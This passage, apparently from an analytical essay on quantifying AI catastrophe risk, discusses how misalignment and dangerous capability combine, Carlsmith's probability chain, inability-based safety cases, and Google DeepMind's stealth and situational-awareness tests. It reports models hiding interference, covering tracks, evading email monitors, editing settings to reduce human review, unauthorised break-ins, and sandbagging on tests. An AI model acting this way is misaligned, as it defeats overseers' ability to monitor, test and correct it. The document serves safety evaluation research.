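| Every capable model is misaligned (upper limit) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

Assuming independence can make the estimate too low by a factor of at most one divided by the larger of P(M) and P(C), which is about 3.3 in this example. The error can be much larger when both conditions are rare. If each has a probability of 1 in 100, independence gives 1 in 10,000, but the true figure could be as high as 1 in 100. Reactor analysts can similarly underestimate the chance that backup generators fail together if the generators all run on the same batch of bad fuel.

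### What the joint state gains

Take the case in which 60 of the 100 capable models are misaligned. Those 60 are also a fifth of the 300 misaligned models, so P(C given M) is 0.2. Now suppose that a model in the joint state has a 0.05 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a misaligned but weak model has almost none. The conversion factor for misalignment alone is then:

P(catastrophe given M) = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

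If every misaligned model becomes dangerously capable while its inclinations stay the same, P(C given M) rises to 1. The conversion factor for misalignment alone then rises from 0.01 to 0.05, while the factor for misalignment combined with dangerous capability stays at 0.05.

| | Before | After every misaligned model becomes capable |
|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P(M and C) | 0.06 | 0.3 |
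| Conversion factor from M alone | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Conversion factor from M and C | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Risk of catastrophe per deployment | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The two methods give the same total risk as long as the analyst uses an up-to-date conversion factor. Before the change, 0.3 × 0.01 and 0.06 × 0.05 both equal 0.003. The results differ when an analyst applies an old factor to new models. An analyst who counted misaligned models would still find 300, multiply by the old 0.01 and report no change, although the risk had risen fivefold. An analyst who counted models in the joint state would find 300 instead of 60 and report the increase. The second analyst has to keep testing capabilities, but the results of those tests enter the count instead of the conversion factor, which nobody can observe.

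The constant 0.05 rests on the strong assumption that a model just above the capability threshold is as dangerous as one far above it. Suppose instead that 50 of the 60 models are just above the threshold, with a 0.02 chance each of causing a catastrophe, and the other 10 are far above it, with a 0.2 chance each. The average is still 0.05. If the 50 later became as capable as the 10, the factor would rise to 0.2 without any model crossing the threshold.

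How much this matters depends on whether danger rises in steps or gradually. Soares argues for steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, because a system that gets 90 per cent of the way through working out how a nanomachine would behave can't build one with 90 per cent of the effect. Soares also thinks that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If so, a threshold in the right place would separate nearly harmless models from extremely dangerous ones, and a constant factor might be a fair approximation. Carlsmith replied that the first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and that planes took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. If AI develops more like that, the factor will rise as models move further past the threshold.

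### Whether capable models are misaligned more often

There are reasons to expect dependence between misalignment and dangerous capability in both directions. The evidence for each direction is thin, and some of it comes from incidents at a single company.

The same training can make a model both more capable and misaligned, which is one reason to expect capable models to be misaligned more often. Anthropic's decision to drop some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible may be an example. A model that doesn't give up will probably finish more hard tasks, but it may also keep going when it should stop.

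A shared cause of this kind can make the two properties correlated across all models even if they are unrelated within each developer's models. Suppose half of the 1,000 models come from developers who train hard for persistence, and 50 per cent of those models are misaligned and 15 per cent are dangerously capable. For the other half, the figures are 10 per cent and 5 per cent. Overall, 30 per cent of models are misaligned and 10 per cent are dangerously capable, as before. But the expected number with both properties is 40, not 30, because the developers who train hard for persistence produce most of the misaligned models and most of the capable ones.

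Training can also change one property without much effect on the other, as when Huang and colleagues retrained a model on its worst motives. So the link between misalignment and dangerous capability probably depends on what developers train for, and an estimate of P(M given C) from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

Capability could also lead to misalignment by making scheming possible. If the analyst defines M as scheming, M must depend partly on capability, because a weak model can't scheme. If M covers only inclinations, capability leads to misalignment only if greater ability changes what a model is inclined to do.

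The best-known argument linking misalignment to dangerous capability concerns power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the claim that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. The claim rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith's definition also relies on this idea. On this argument, a model with a slightly wrong goal might be harmless until it became able to work out how more power would help it achieve that goal.

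Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the argument. The case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and Thorstad finds that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. That would leave the dependence between capability and misalignment unproved, though it wouldn't show that they are independent.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how much planning a difficult task requires. Soares argues that any system able to design something that works in the real world must focus its thinking on consequences, which he counts as planning in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith is less sure. Evolution produced squirrels that store nuts for the winter but don't take every other step that would help them survive it, and DeepMind's AlphaStar carries out clever plans in the game StarCraft that wouldn't carry over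 to strategy elsewhere. If AI can do dangerous work in this narrower way, a model could be very capable without the general planning that is supposed to lead it to seek power.

Scheming could also make misalignment and capability dependent among deployed models, by helping capable misaligned models pass testing. Suppose the two properties are independent after training, with 30 per cent of both weak and capable models misaligned. Tests stop 80 per cent of the misaligned weak models but only 20 per cent of the misaligned capable ones, which are better at hiding their misalignment, and all the aligned models pass. About 26 per cent of the capable models that reach deployment are then misaligned, compared with about 8 per cent of the weak ones.

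The strength of this effect depends on how often models deceive their testers. Carlsmith thought ordinary testing would reveal many alignment problems unless a model successfully pretended to be better than it was. He regarded such pretence as fairly specific behaviour, since a model would have to care about being deployed, and gain enough from it, to bother. In Lynch and colleagues' simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro often hid its interference and the eleven other models almost never did. Ability alone also seems a poor explanation of this difference, because it is hard to believe that only one of the twelve models was able to hide its interference.

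More capable models may instead be misaligned less often, because they may understand better what people want. One of Anthropic's incidents fits this. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to hold back when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and a more perceptive model might need fewer clues. The company's newer models also scored much better than Mythos 5 on its test for this kind of misalignment, but the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from greater ability and how much from different training.

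However, a model can understand what people want without caring about it. Carlsmith's example is a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent wouldn't lead it to see that it ought to try to win, even once it had learned what people mean by "ought". Better understanding does prevent honest mistakes, but M excludes those, so this safety benefit of greater ability doesn't lower P(M given C).

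Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. As Carlsmith points out, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, the thesis concerns only what is possible. Intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in the systems people build, so the thesis doesn't justify multiplying P(M) by P(C).

Developers might also weaken or reverse the link by being more careful with their strongest models. Carlsmith expects them to have strong incentives to prevent failures on the scale of trillions of dollars, although some will be less responsible than others and competition will put pressure on the rest. The 0.6 in the worked example is therefore only an illustration, and the present evidence doesn't rule out 0.1.

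### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Carlsmith's 2021 report contains the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to a sequence of this kind. It estimates the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, with each step conditional on all the earlier ones. APS systems are the advanced, planning, strategically aware systems described earlier.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
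|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
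| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every step. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. With low and high estimates for each step, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and even Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent "depending on my mood".

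In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. In November 2025 Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and isn't based on new probabilities for the six steps.

The chain doesn't estimate P(M and C), because most of its steps are about whether something will happen anywhere in the world by 2070, whereas the joint state concerns a single deployed model. But Carlsmith conditions each step on the ones before it, as the formula for the joint state requires. His 40 per cent for alignment difficulty, for example, is conditional on people being able to build APS systems and having good reasons to.

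### Whether multiplying many steps makes the answer too low

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already attacked this style of estimate in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* in 2016. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump had to pass and given each a 50 per cent chance. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

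Yudkowsky blames three habits. People estimate each stage's probability from how things look today, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

Soares applied this argument to Carlsmith's report. Someone who puts every step near 50 per cent to seem reasonably uncertain will get about 1.5 per cent from six steps and 12.5 per cent from three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method. His own estimate of the risk was 77 per cent with three steps and 69 per cent with all six, and he took the drop as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

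Soares also thinks that the early steps coming true should raise the probability of the later ones more than people expect. If the first few surprising stages of a forecast come true, they probably share a cause that will tend to bring about the rest. In reply, Carlsmith mentioned having considered a higher figure for the fifth step, since worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may often be worlds in which AI goes on to disempower everyone.

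Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection in the original report. It includes a three-step version of the argument, which also comes to about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith warns there that using fewer steps can hide how many conditions must hold for an argument to be true. In the later exchange, Carlsmith gave the example of predicting that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. That prediction requires several unlikely events, so anyone assessing it should multiply the probabilities. Where steps share a common cause, Carlsmith would make that cause a separate step.

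In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the programmer Jeff Kaufman defended the general method of estimating a probability by breaking it into steps. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics working "ridiculous", but Kaufman pointed out that it had used conditional probabilities all along. He says businesses do much better when they break a customer's path to a purchase into steps than when they guess the final rate. But he agrees that it is really hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps happen, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

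The objection identifies a real bias, but that bias doesn't explain most of the disagreement about Carlsmith's conclusion. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, the researcher Rohin Shah put different numbers into the same six steps and got 3 per cent, later adjusted to about 4. Soares got 69 per cent. Going from three steps to six lowered Soares's estimate by only 8 percentage points, so most of the gap between Soares and Shah comes from their different views about AI.

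An estimate of P(M and C) has only two steps, so guessing middling probabilities distorts it less than it would with more steps. Two guesses of 50 per cent give 25 per cent. Yudkowsky's point about imagining that the earlier steps have happened still applies fully. To estimate P(M given C), an analyst has to picture a model that can already complete a route to catastrophe, and ask how its developer trained it and what it might have hidden in testing. An analyst who pictures today's average model instead is estimating P(M), and has unintentionally assumed that M and C are independent.

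### How working models handle independence

People who build quantitative models of AI risk often assume independence because they have no good alternative. SaferAI, the organisation behind Touzet and colleagues' work on risk modelling, has built nine models of cyberattacks by people using AI. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The modellers treat these factors as independent, which they acknowledge is a limitation. For example, profitable attacks would presumably attract more attempts, and heavy losses would push companies to improve their defences.

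SaferAI's modellers could represent such links with copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. They have not done so because experts would also have to estimate the extra parameters, and poor estimates might not improve the models. These models cover misuse rather than misalignment, and SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

Carlsmith's six steps allow for dependence by conditioning each on the one before, but his range of 1 to 40 per cent raises the problem again, because it comes from setting all the steps' probabilities low together or high together. Carlsmith also tried drawing each step's probability at random from a range, which narrowed the spread a little but missed some of the correlations. Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk takes the expected harm separately for each type of misalignment, so it can account for dependence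 as long as the assessor estimates the harm for models with that type of misalignment, not for models in general.

An analyst with no good estimate of the dependence between misalignment and capability can still report a range. In the worked example, a conversion factor of 0.05 gives a risk per deployment of 0.0015 if the two are independent, and 0.003 if 60 per cent of capable models are misaligned. The risk can't exceed 0.005, its value if every capable model were misaligned. The analyst can calculate this ceiling from P(C) and the conversion factor alone, without estimating the probability of misalignment. If P(C) is small enough, the ceiling may be low enough that the analyst doesn't need to estimate the dependence.

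## Arguing that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe

P(M and C) can't exceed P(C), so a developer can limit the probability of the joint state by showing that its model is very unlikely to be above the capability threshold. It doesn't have to prove anything about alignment.

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind still thought severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its own situation, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

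Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for the claim that a system could not cause the harm even if it tried. Such an argument usually forms part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected that the first safety cases for advanced AI would rely on inability arguments, which were already fairly well established, and that later ones mostly would not.

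### The original version

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) borrows the safety case from British industry and describes four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. It compares these arguments to reasons for thinking that a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is a baby who can't walk (inability), the robber is in jail (control), the robber is firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness), or a reliable security manager vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

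An inability argument lowers P(C), the probability that the model has dangerous capabilities, and a trustworthiness argument lowers P(M given C), the probability that a model with those capabilities is misaligned. Control arguments mostly lower the conversion factor, but a control that removes something the model needs to cause a catastrophe would lower P(C) instead.

Clymer and colleagues count a system as unable to cause a catastrophe only if it could not do so in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A model that meets this standard is below the capability threshold wherever it runs. A model that is harmless only because it lacks internet access would not meet the standard, though it might be below the threshold in its current deployment.

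The argument starts with a red team, a group that looks for ways to make the system cause harm. The team lists strategies that the system or its users might follow. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which any system capable of those strategies should be able to do. For example, a system might copy itself across the internet and earn money to build up large resources. One suggested proxy task for this strategy is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online jobs.

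Testers then train the system on human demonstrations of the tasks and check that it still fails. The developer also has to argue that:

- this training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has;
- the system won't gain the ability later, as it learns or as people modify it;
- the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the system and its users are.

The last two are hard to prove, so Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety. Testers can give the system easier versions of each task, or single steps from it. If it fails even those, it would have to improve a great deal to become dangerous.

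### The UK template

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI to turn this outline into a template for developers. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote it for hackers who use AI, which is a form of misuse, but the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* suggests that it should work well in other areas too. It has five main steps:

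1. The developer starts from a claim about harm, such as "deploying this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk".
2. It divides the harm into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
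3. It chooses proxy tasks for each risk model. The example uses hacking puzzles, some about finding weaknesses and others about exploiting them.
4. It decides how to run the tests. The AI can work alone or with hints from a person, or researchers can compare people who have the AI with people who don't.
5. It sets a threshold and compares the results with it. In the example, the threshold is the score at which the AI's help would bring the data analyst up to the level of a security professional with one to three years' experience. Ideally, evaluators find that score by having people of both kinds attempt the tasks.

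Developers need to test only the easiest risk models, because an AI that can't help with the simplest dangerous attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. To apply Goemans and colleagues' template to an AI that is both misaligned and dangerously capable, an analyst would treat the AI itself as the attacker. The researchers leave that extension to future work.

A developer creates a safety margin by setting the threshold below the score at which the AI becomes dangerous. Suppose the AI becomes dangerous at 60 per cent and the developer sets the threshold at 40 per cent. Users could then find ways to raise the score by almost 20 points without making the AI dangerous.

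Goemans and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the template, and improvements made after deployment are among the most serious. Users can give a model better prompts, tools and supporting software, and sometimes train it further. Evaluators can follow public leaderboards and technical forums to learn which improvements work, but some users have reasons to keep theirs secret. A government's hackers might also have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. The template relies on cautious thresholds to cover both cases, but nobody can know how large the margin should be if the improvements are secret.

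Tests also can't cover new kinds of attack, because nobody can write a test for a method that doesn't exist yet. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline. Harm could happen too fast for these measures to prevent it. A developer would also have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product, and couldn't withdraw it if the model's weights were public.

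The tests can also be badly chosen. Developers in a hurry to release may pick tasks their system does badly on, and the list of risk models may be incomplete because governments may keep some attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues think the difficulty of knowing whether any such analysis is complete may be the main challenge for AI safety cases.

The AI Security Institute considers the template good enough for systems with low capabilities, but says that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold. If the threshold is 40 per cent, a model that scores 5 per cent is probably safe even if the threshold is badly wrong, but a small error in the threshold or the test could reverse the conclusion for a model that scores 38 per cent.

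### Inability to scheme and inability to do harm

A misaligned model could be harmless because it can't scheme, or because its scheming wouldn't get it anywhere. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a report led by Apollo Research, separate these arguments by splitting the probability of harm from scheming into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

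A scheming-inability argument is meant to show that P(can scheme) is low. To scheme, a model must recognise that someone with opposing goals oversees it and could stop it from achieving its own. It must then evade the oversight, try to change the overseer's goals, or comply until it has a better opportunity to act.

In a harm-inability argument, the claim is that P(harm | will scheme) is low even without special precautions. The model may try hard to deceive people but lack the skills to do serious damage. Balesni and colleagues say that tests designed around misuse often miss some of these skills, such as sabotaging AI research or persuading a military officer to do something extreme.

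The two arguments affect different parts of the joint state, and the effect of scheming inability depends on how the analyst defines misalignment.

| | Inability to scheme | Inability to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| If M means scheming | Lowers P(M) | Lowers P(C given M) |
| If M means only a bad inclination | Lowers P(C), for routes that require concealment | Lowers P(C) |
| What could still go wrong | Harm done openly, or sabotage that a person trained into the model | A route that nobody listed |

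If misalignment (M) is defined by a model's inclinations, then the model's failure on a test of scheming ability is evidence only against dangerous capability (C). Using that result to lower P(M) as well would count the same evidence twice.

Harm can also occur without scheming. Balesni and colleagues mention that a person could secretly train a model to plant security flaws on cue, even if the model could not have devised the plan itself. An argument that the models were incapable of scheming would not have ruled out the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, since the models made no attempt to hide the evidence.

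### Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, put together a scheming-inability case at Google DeepMind and tested it on seven models. They argue that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming:

- Basic situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about its own deployment and use them.
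- Top human-level stealth is the ability to get round oversight as well as the best 5 per cent of people could.

The high bar for stealth is based on a comparison with employees. Companies review their staff's work and monitor their computers, which Phuong and colleagues say has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If AI systems get at least as much oversight and resemble people in the relevant ways, they should need similar skill to evade it.

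Lacking either ability is enough to make the model safe from this kind of harm, because the argument requires both. A model that could doctor its logs but doesn't realise that they exist will leave evidence behind. A model that knows about the logs but can't doctor them will also get caught. If S stands for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient awareness, then, for routes that depend on scheming:

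P(C) ≤ P(S and A) ≤ min(P(S), P(A))

A developer who is confident that a model lacks one ability can therefore be uncertain about the other.

The tests measure ability, not inclination, so the instructions tell the model to be stealthy or to break rules. Each of the five stealth tests has an official task, a secret task and some form of oversight. A model passes if it does better than the top half of the people who tried the same test. Phuong and colleagues didn't use the top 5 per cent here because too few people took part.

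| Stealth test | Secret task | Best result | People's result | Did any model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Make a user miss a meeting, and remove the evidence | 65 out of 100; most models scored below 20 | 76 | No |
| Decision sabotage | Get a person to hire the weaker candidate without becoming suspicious | 45% of attempts | 32% | Yes |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Handle support tickets faster by breaking rules when a check is unlikely | 49% of the maximum score | Slightly ahead of most models | Yes, one |
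| Classifier evasion | Get confidential information past an imperfect email monitor | 16% of attempts | 56% | No |
| Oversight pattern | Work out which emails the monitor scans, and use the others | 35% of attempts | Slightly lower | Yes, narrowly |

Each of the eleven situational awareness tests puts the model on a simulated computer, where a problem it hasn't been told about blocks its task. Its settings might limit how much it can write, or a database tool it needs might be switched off. The model has to notice the problem and fix it, often by editing its own settings. It passes a test if it succeeds in more than 20 per cent of its attempts.

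The inability argument fails only if a model passes at least four of the five stealth tests and at least nine of the eleven awareness tests. Phuong and colleagues also apply a result below either threshold to the model's immediate successors, so the gap between the score and the threshold serves as a safety margin.

They report that the most capable models passed two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven awareness tests, and they conclude that the models could not cause severe harm by scheming. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two stealth tests, decision sabotage and oversight pattern. Their detailed results also list a pass for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on a third, strategic rule-breaking, but no single model passed more than two. The three awareness tests that Deep Think passed involved switching on a disabled tool, reading its own logs and gaining access to a blocked folder. On four of the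 other eight awareness tests, no model succeeded even once.

The models were much further below the limit for awareness than the limit for stealth, so the argument relied more on their lack of awareness. But Phuong and colleagues expected awareness to improve soon, because the tests the models failed didn't require fundamentally different abilities from the tests they passed.

These results apply only to the models tested, which are all now old. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported similar scores for an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, which passed three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests it attempted. It did much worse than its predecessors on oversight pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. In its summary, as given in Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company describes gains on misalignment tests without giving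 details and calls the model too inconsistent.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) made stealth and situational awareness one of its formal thresholds. The company treats a model below all its thresholds as an acceptable risk based on capability alone. If a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness threshold, the company can still accept the risk because its safeguards are good enough or because the model is very unlikely to be inclined to cause significant harm. The company considers capability first and misalignment only among capable models, the same order as in P(C) × P(M given C).

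### Whether severe harm requires these abilities

The claim that a model needs top human-level stealth to cause severe harm depends on oversight being good, and the events of 2026 cast doubt on whether it is. Some of the companies that Claude models broke into didn't notice, even though the models weren't hiding, and METR's researcher got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. Under oversight like this, a model might need much less stealth than the best 5 per cent of people have.

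None of these incidents caused severe harm, so they don't refute the claim. Sabotaging a research programme for months would probably take far more concealment than a single break-in. Anthropic has also improved its monitors since then. But the level of stealth a model needs depends on where it runs, so a developer can't set one level for every deployment.

AI models also have advantages that don't come from skill at deception. In the hiring test, they did at least as well as human saboteurs partly because they replied faster, and people came to rely on them more. When Phuong and colleagues slowed Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, its success rate fell by 8 percentage points. They also found that the models' methods weren't sophisticated and that people under time pressure are surprisingly easy to influence.

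Doubt about this claim limits how far testing can lower P(C). A model can be dangerously capable only if the claim is wrong or the model has both abilities, so:

P(C) ≤ P(the claim is wrong) + P(S and A)

Suppose the claim has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the model has a 2 per cent chance of having both abilities. P(C) is then at most 12 per cent. Even perfect tests of stealth and awareness could lower this bound only to 10 per cent. To lower it further, the developer would have to study the routes to harm, for instance by having a red team look for routes that need little stealth.

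### Whether testers brought out the model's full ability

A low score is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the evaluators drew out its best performance, a process known as elicitation. The UK template's most demanding standard requires tools, supporting software and extra training on the tasks. Evaluators should continue until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little improvement.

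Phuong and colleagues did less than this. They tuned their prompts for the Gemini models and reused the best ones for the other models, which they acknowledge makes those results less certain. They took no precautions against a model underperforming on purpose. They found that models did much better on the awareness tests when told about the relevant settings.

They take this as confirmation that the models lacked awareness of their situation, rather than the skill to act on it. That seems right, but it also suggests that a deployed model could easily gain that awareness. A company might give its agents a manual explaining their permissions, settings and logs to make them more useful. A test without the manual would then underestimate what those agents could do.

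Extra training meant to bring out a model's ability can instead cause a test to underestimate it. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that could solve physics problems either by working out exact equations or by writing a simulation. If the training examples all use equations, the model may stop trying simulations, even if it is much better at them.

Developers acknowledge this uncertainty. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report argued that its model had weak deception abilities on complex tasks, but added that the company was not highly confident in how well it had elicited them. Google DeepMind says outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing its risks, though it doesn't expect this for AI research. With a misaligned model, much of the improvement could come from the developer's own engineers, who have strong reasons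 to keep making their agents work better.

### Whether failing the test means failing the real task

The reasoning behind a proxy task is that any model able to do the real task could also pass the test, so a model that fails the test can't do the real task. The test therefore has to be easier than the real task. Phuong and colleagues aimed for this, and they warn that a model that passes their tests isn't necessarily a real threat. But a capable model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability to cause harm.

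Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerously capable before testing, and that weak models always fail. If 5 per cent of dangerously capable models would also fail, a failed test lowers P(C) to about 0.6 per cent. If 30 per cent would fail, P(C) is still about 3.2 per cent:

P(C | fail) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.032

Running more tests helps only if they don't share the same weakness. Five tests built around similar office software could all miss the same capable model.

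Developers could check a proxy task by giving it to people known to have the real skill, since a test that skilled people often fail can't show much about a model. At Google DeepMind, for example, people scored unexpectedly low on strategic rule-breaking. Phuong and colleagues suspect this was because the test was long and complicated and people took it less seriously than the models did. The groups were also small, with only five people on that test and five on "cover your tracks".

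A model that fails every attempt at a task in testing may still be able to do it occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Pro never fully solved the "cover your tracks" task in 50 attempts, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate extends to about 7 per cent. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would have about a 60 per cent chance of failing all 50. If thousands of copies of such a model tried the same task in real use, some would probably succeed.

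A model can fail a capability test and still sometimes succeed at the task. In one awareness test, the agent had to change its own settings so that a person reviewed its actions less often. Deep Think did this in about 15 per cent of attempts, which counted as a fail because the pass mark was 20 per cent. Phuong and colleagues found that lowering the pass mark to 10 per cent would have raised the best awareness score only from three to four out of eleven, so their overall conclusion didn't depend on the exact figure. But a model that succeeds this often at weakening human oversight can hardly be called unable to do it.

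How much an occasional success matters depends on how people respond to the failures. If each failed attempt alerts the company, a model that succeeds only one time in seven will probably get caught before it succeeds, but if people dismiss the failures as bugs, the model can keep trying.

### How much confidence the argument can provide

An inability argument needs every link to hold, and small doubts add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tested this on a small piece of the UK template with seven components. To be 95 per cent confident in the piece as a whole, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component:

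0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and the full argument has many more parts. This calculation treats the doubts as independent. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7 per cent gives almost the same answer, 4.9 per cent, and the overall doubt cannot exceed that even if the seven are related.

If an inability argument is complete, the total doubt is also an upper bound on P(C), because the model can be dangerously capable only if at least one component is false. P(C) may be much lower, since a flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion, but a developer who can't say how much lower can claim only the upper bound.

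Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment. A developer that knew nothing about the conversion factor would have to assume that every misaligned and dangerously capable model causes a catastrophe. To meet the limit for such catastrophes through inability alone, it would need P(C) below 0.1 per cent, which for seven components means about 99.986 per cent confidence in each. With the conversion factor of 0.05 from the earlier example, P(C) could be as high as 2 per cent, which requires about 99.7 per cent confidence in each component.

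Barrett and colleagues suggest that supporting a claim with several arguments might help. If two arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is only 1 per cent. But separate arguments that a model can't scheme and can't do harm may share errors. If both rely on the same team, prompts and supporting software to bring out the model's abilities, a mistake in elicitation could undermine both.

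## When evidence about capability depends on the model being aligned

Poor elicitation is usually an honest mistake. Evaluators write a bad prompt or leave out a useful tool, and the model does worse than it could. A misaligned model could add to this error by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so because it expects a high score to lead to tighter controls, or to more training that would change it.

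It is circular for a developer to use low test scores as evidence that a model is too weak for its misalignment to matter. Low scores are good evidence of weakness only if the model performed as well as it could, and the developer can't assume that without already having reason to think the model is aligned. The tests are therefore least reliable for models that are both misaligned and dangerously capable, which are the ones the analyst wants to count.

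High scores are more trustworthy than low ones. A model can't pass a test of a skill it lacks unless it cheats, so a pass is evidence of ability whether or not the model is aligned.

### What a negative result does to the estimate

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerously capable before testing, and that a dangerously capable model has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned. The probability of the joint state is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. The test detects dangerous capability in 95 per cent of capable models that are aligned, but in only 50 per cent of those that are misaligned. It never gives a false alarm. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

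| | Models | Capability detected | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and misaligned | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Capable and aligned | 240 | 228 | 12 |
| Not dangerously capable | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **258** | **742** |

A model with a negative result is one of the 742 in the last column. Of those, 42 are dangerously capable and 30 are also misaligned:

P(C | negative) = 42 / 742 ≈ 5.7%

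P(M and C | negative) = 30 / 742 ≈ 4.0%

The negative result cut the probability of dangerous capability by about four-fifths, from 30 to 5.7 per cent, but that of the joint state by only a third. The test detected nearly all the capable models that were aligned, so most of the capable models it missed are misaligned. P(M given C) therefore rose from 20 per cent to 30 out of 42, or 71 per cent. An analyst who multiplied the new 5.7 per cent by the old 20 per cent would get 1.1 per cent, less than a third of the right answer.

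P(C) is still an upper limit on P(M and C), but analysts can rely on that limit only if they have calculated P(C) correctly. If evaluators had measured the test's detection rate only on cooperative models, they might assume that it was 95 per cent for every capable model. After a negative result, they would then put P(C) at 2.1 per cent and present that as the upper limit on a probability that is 4.0 per cent.

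The answer depends heavily on how often the test detects capability in misaligned models:

| Detection rate in misaligned capable models | P(C) after a negative result | P(M and C) after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| 24% | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| 0% | 9.3% | 7.8% |

If the test detects 24 per cent of misaligned capable models, a negative result does not change the probability of the joint state. At lower detection rates, a negative result makes the joint state more likely, even though it makes dangerous capability less likely. This happens whenever the test detects misaligned capable models less often than it gives a positive result overall.

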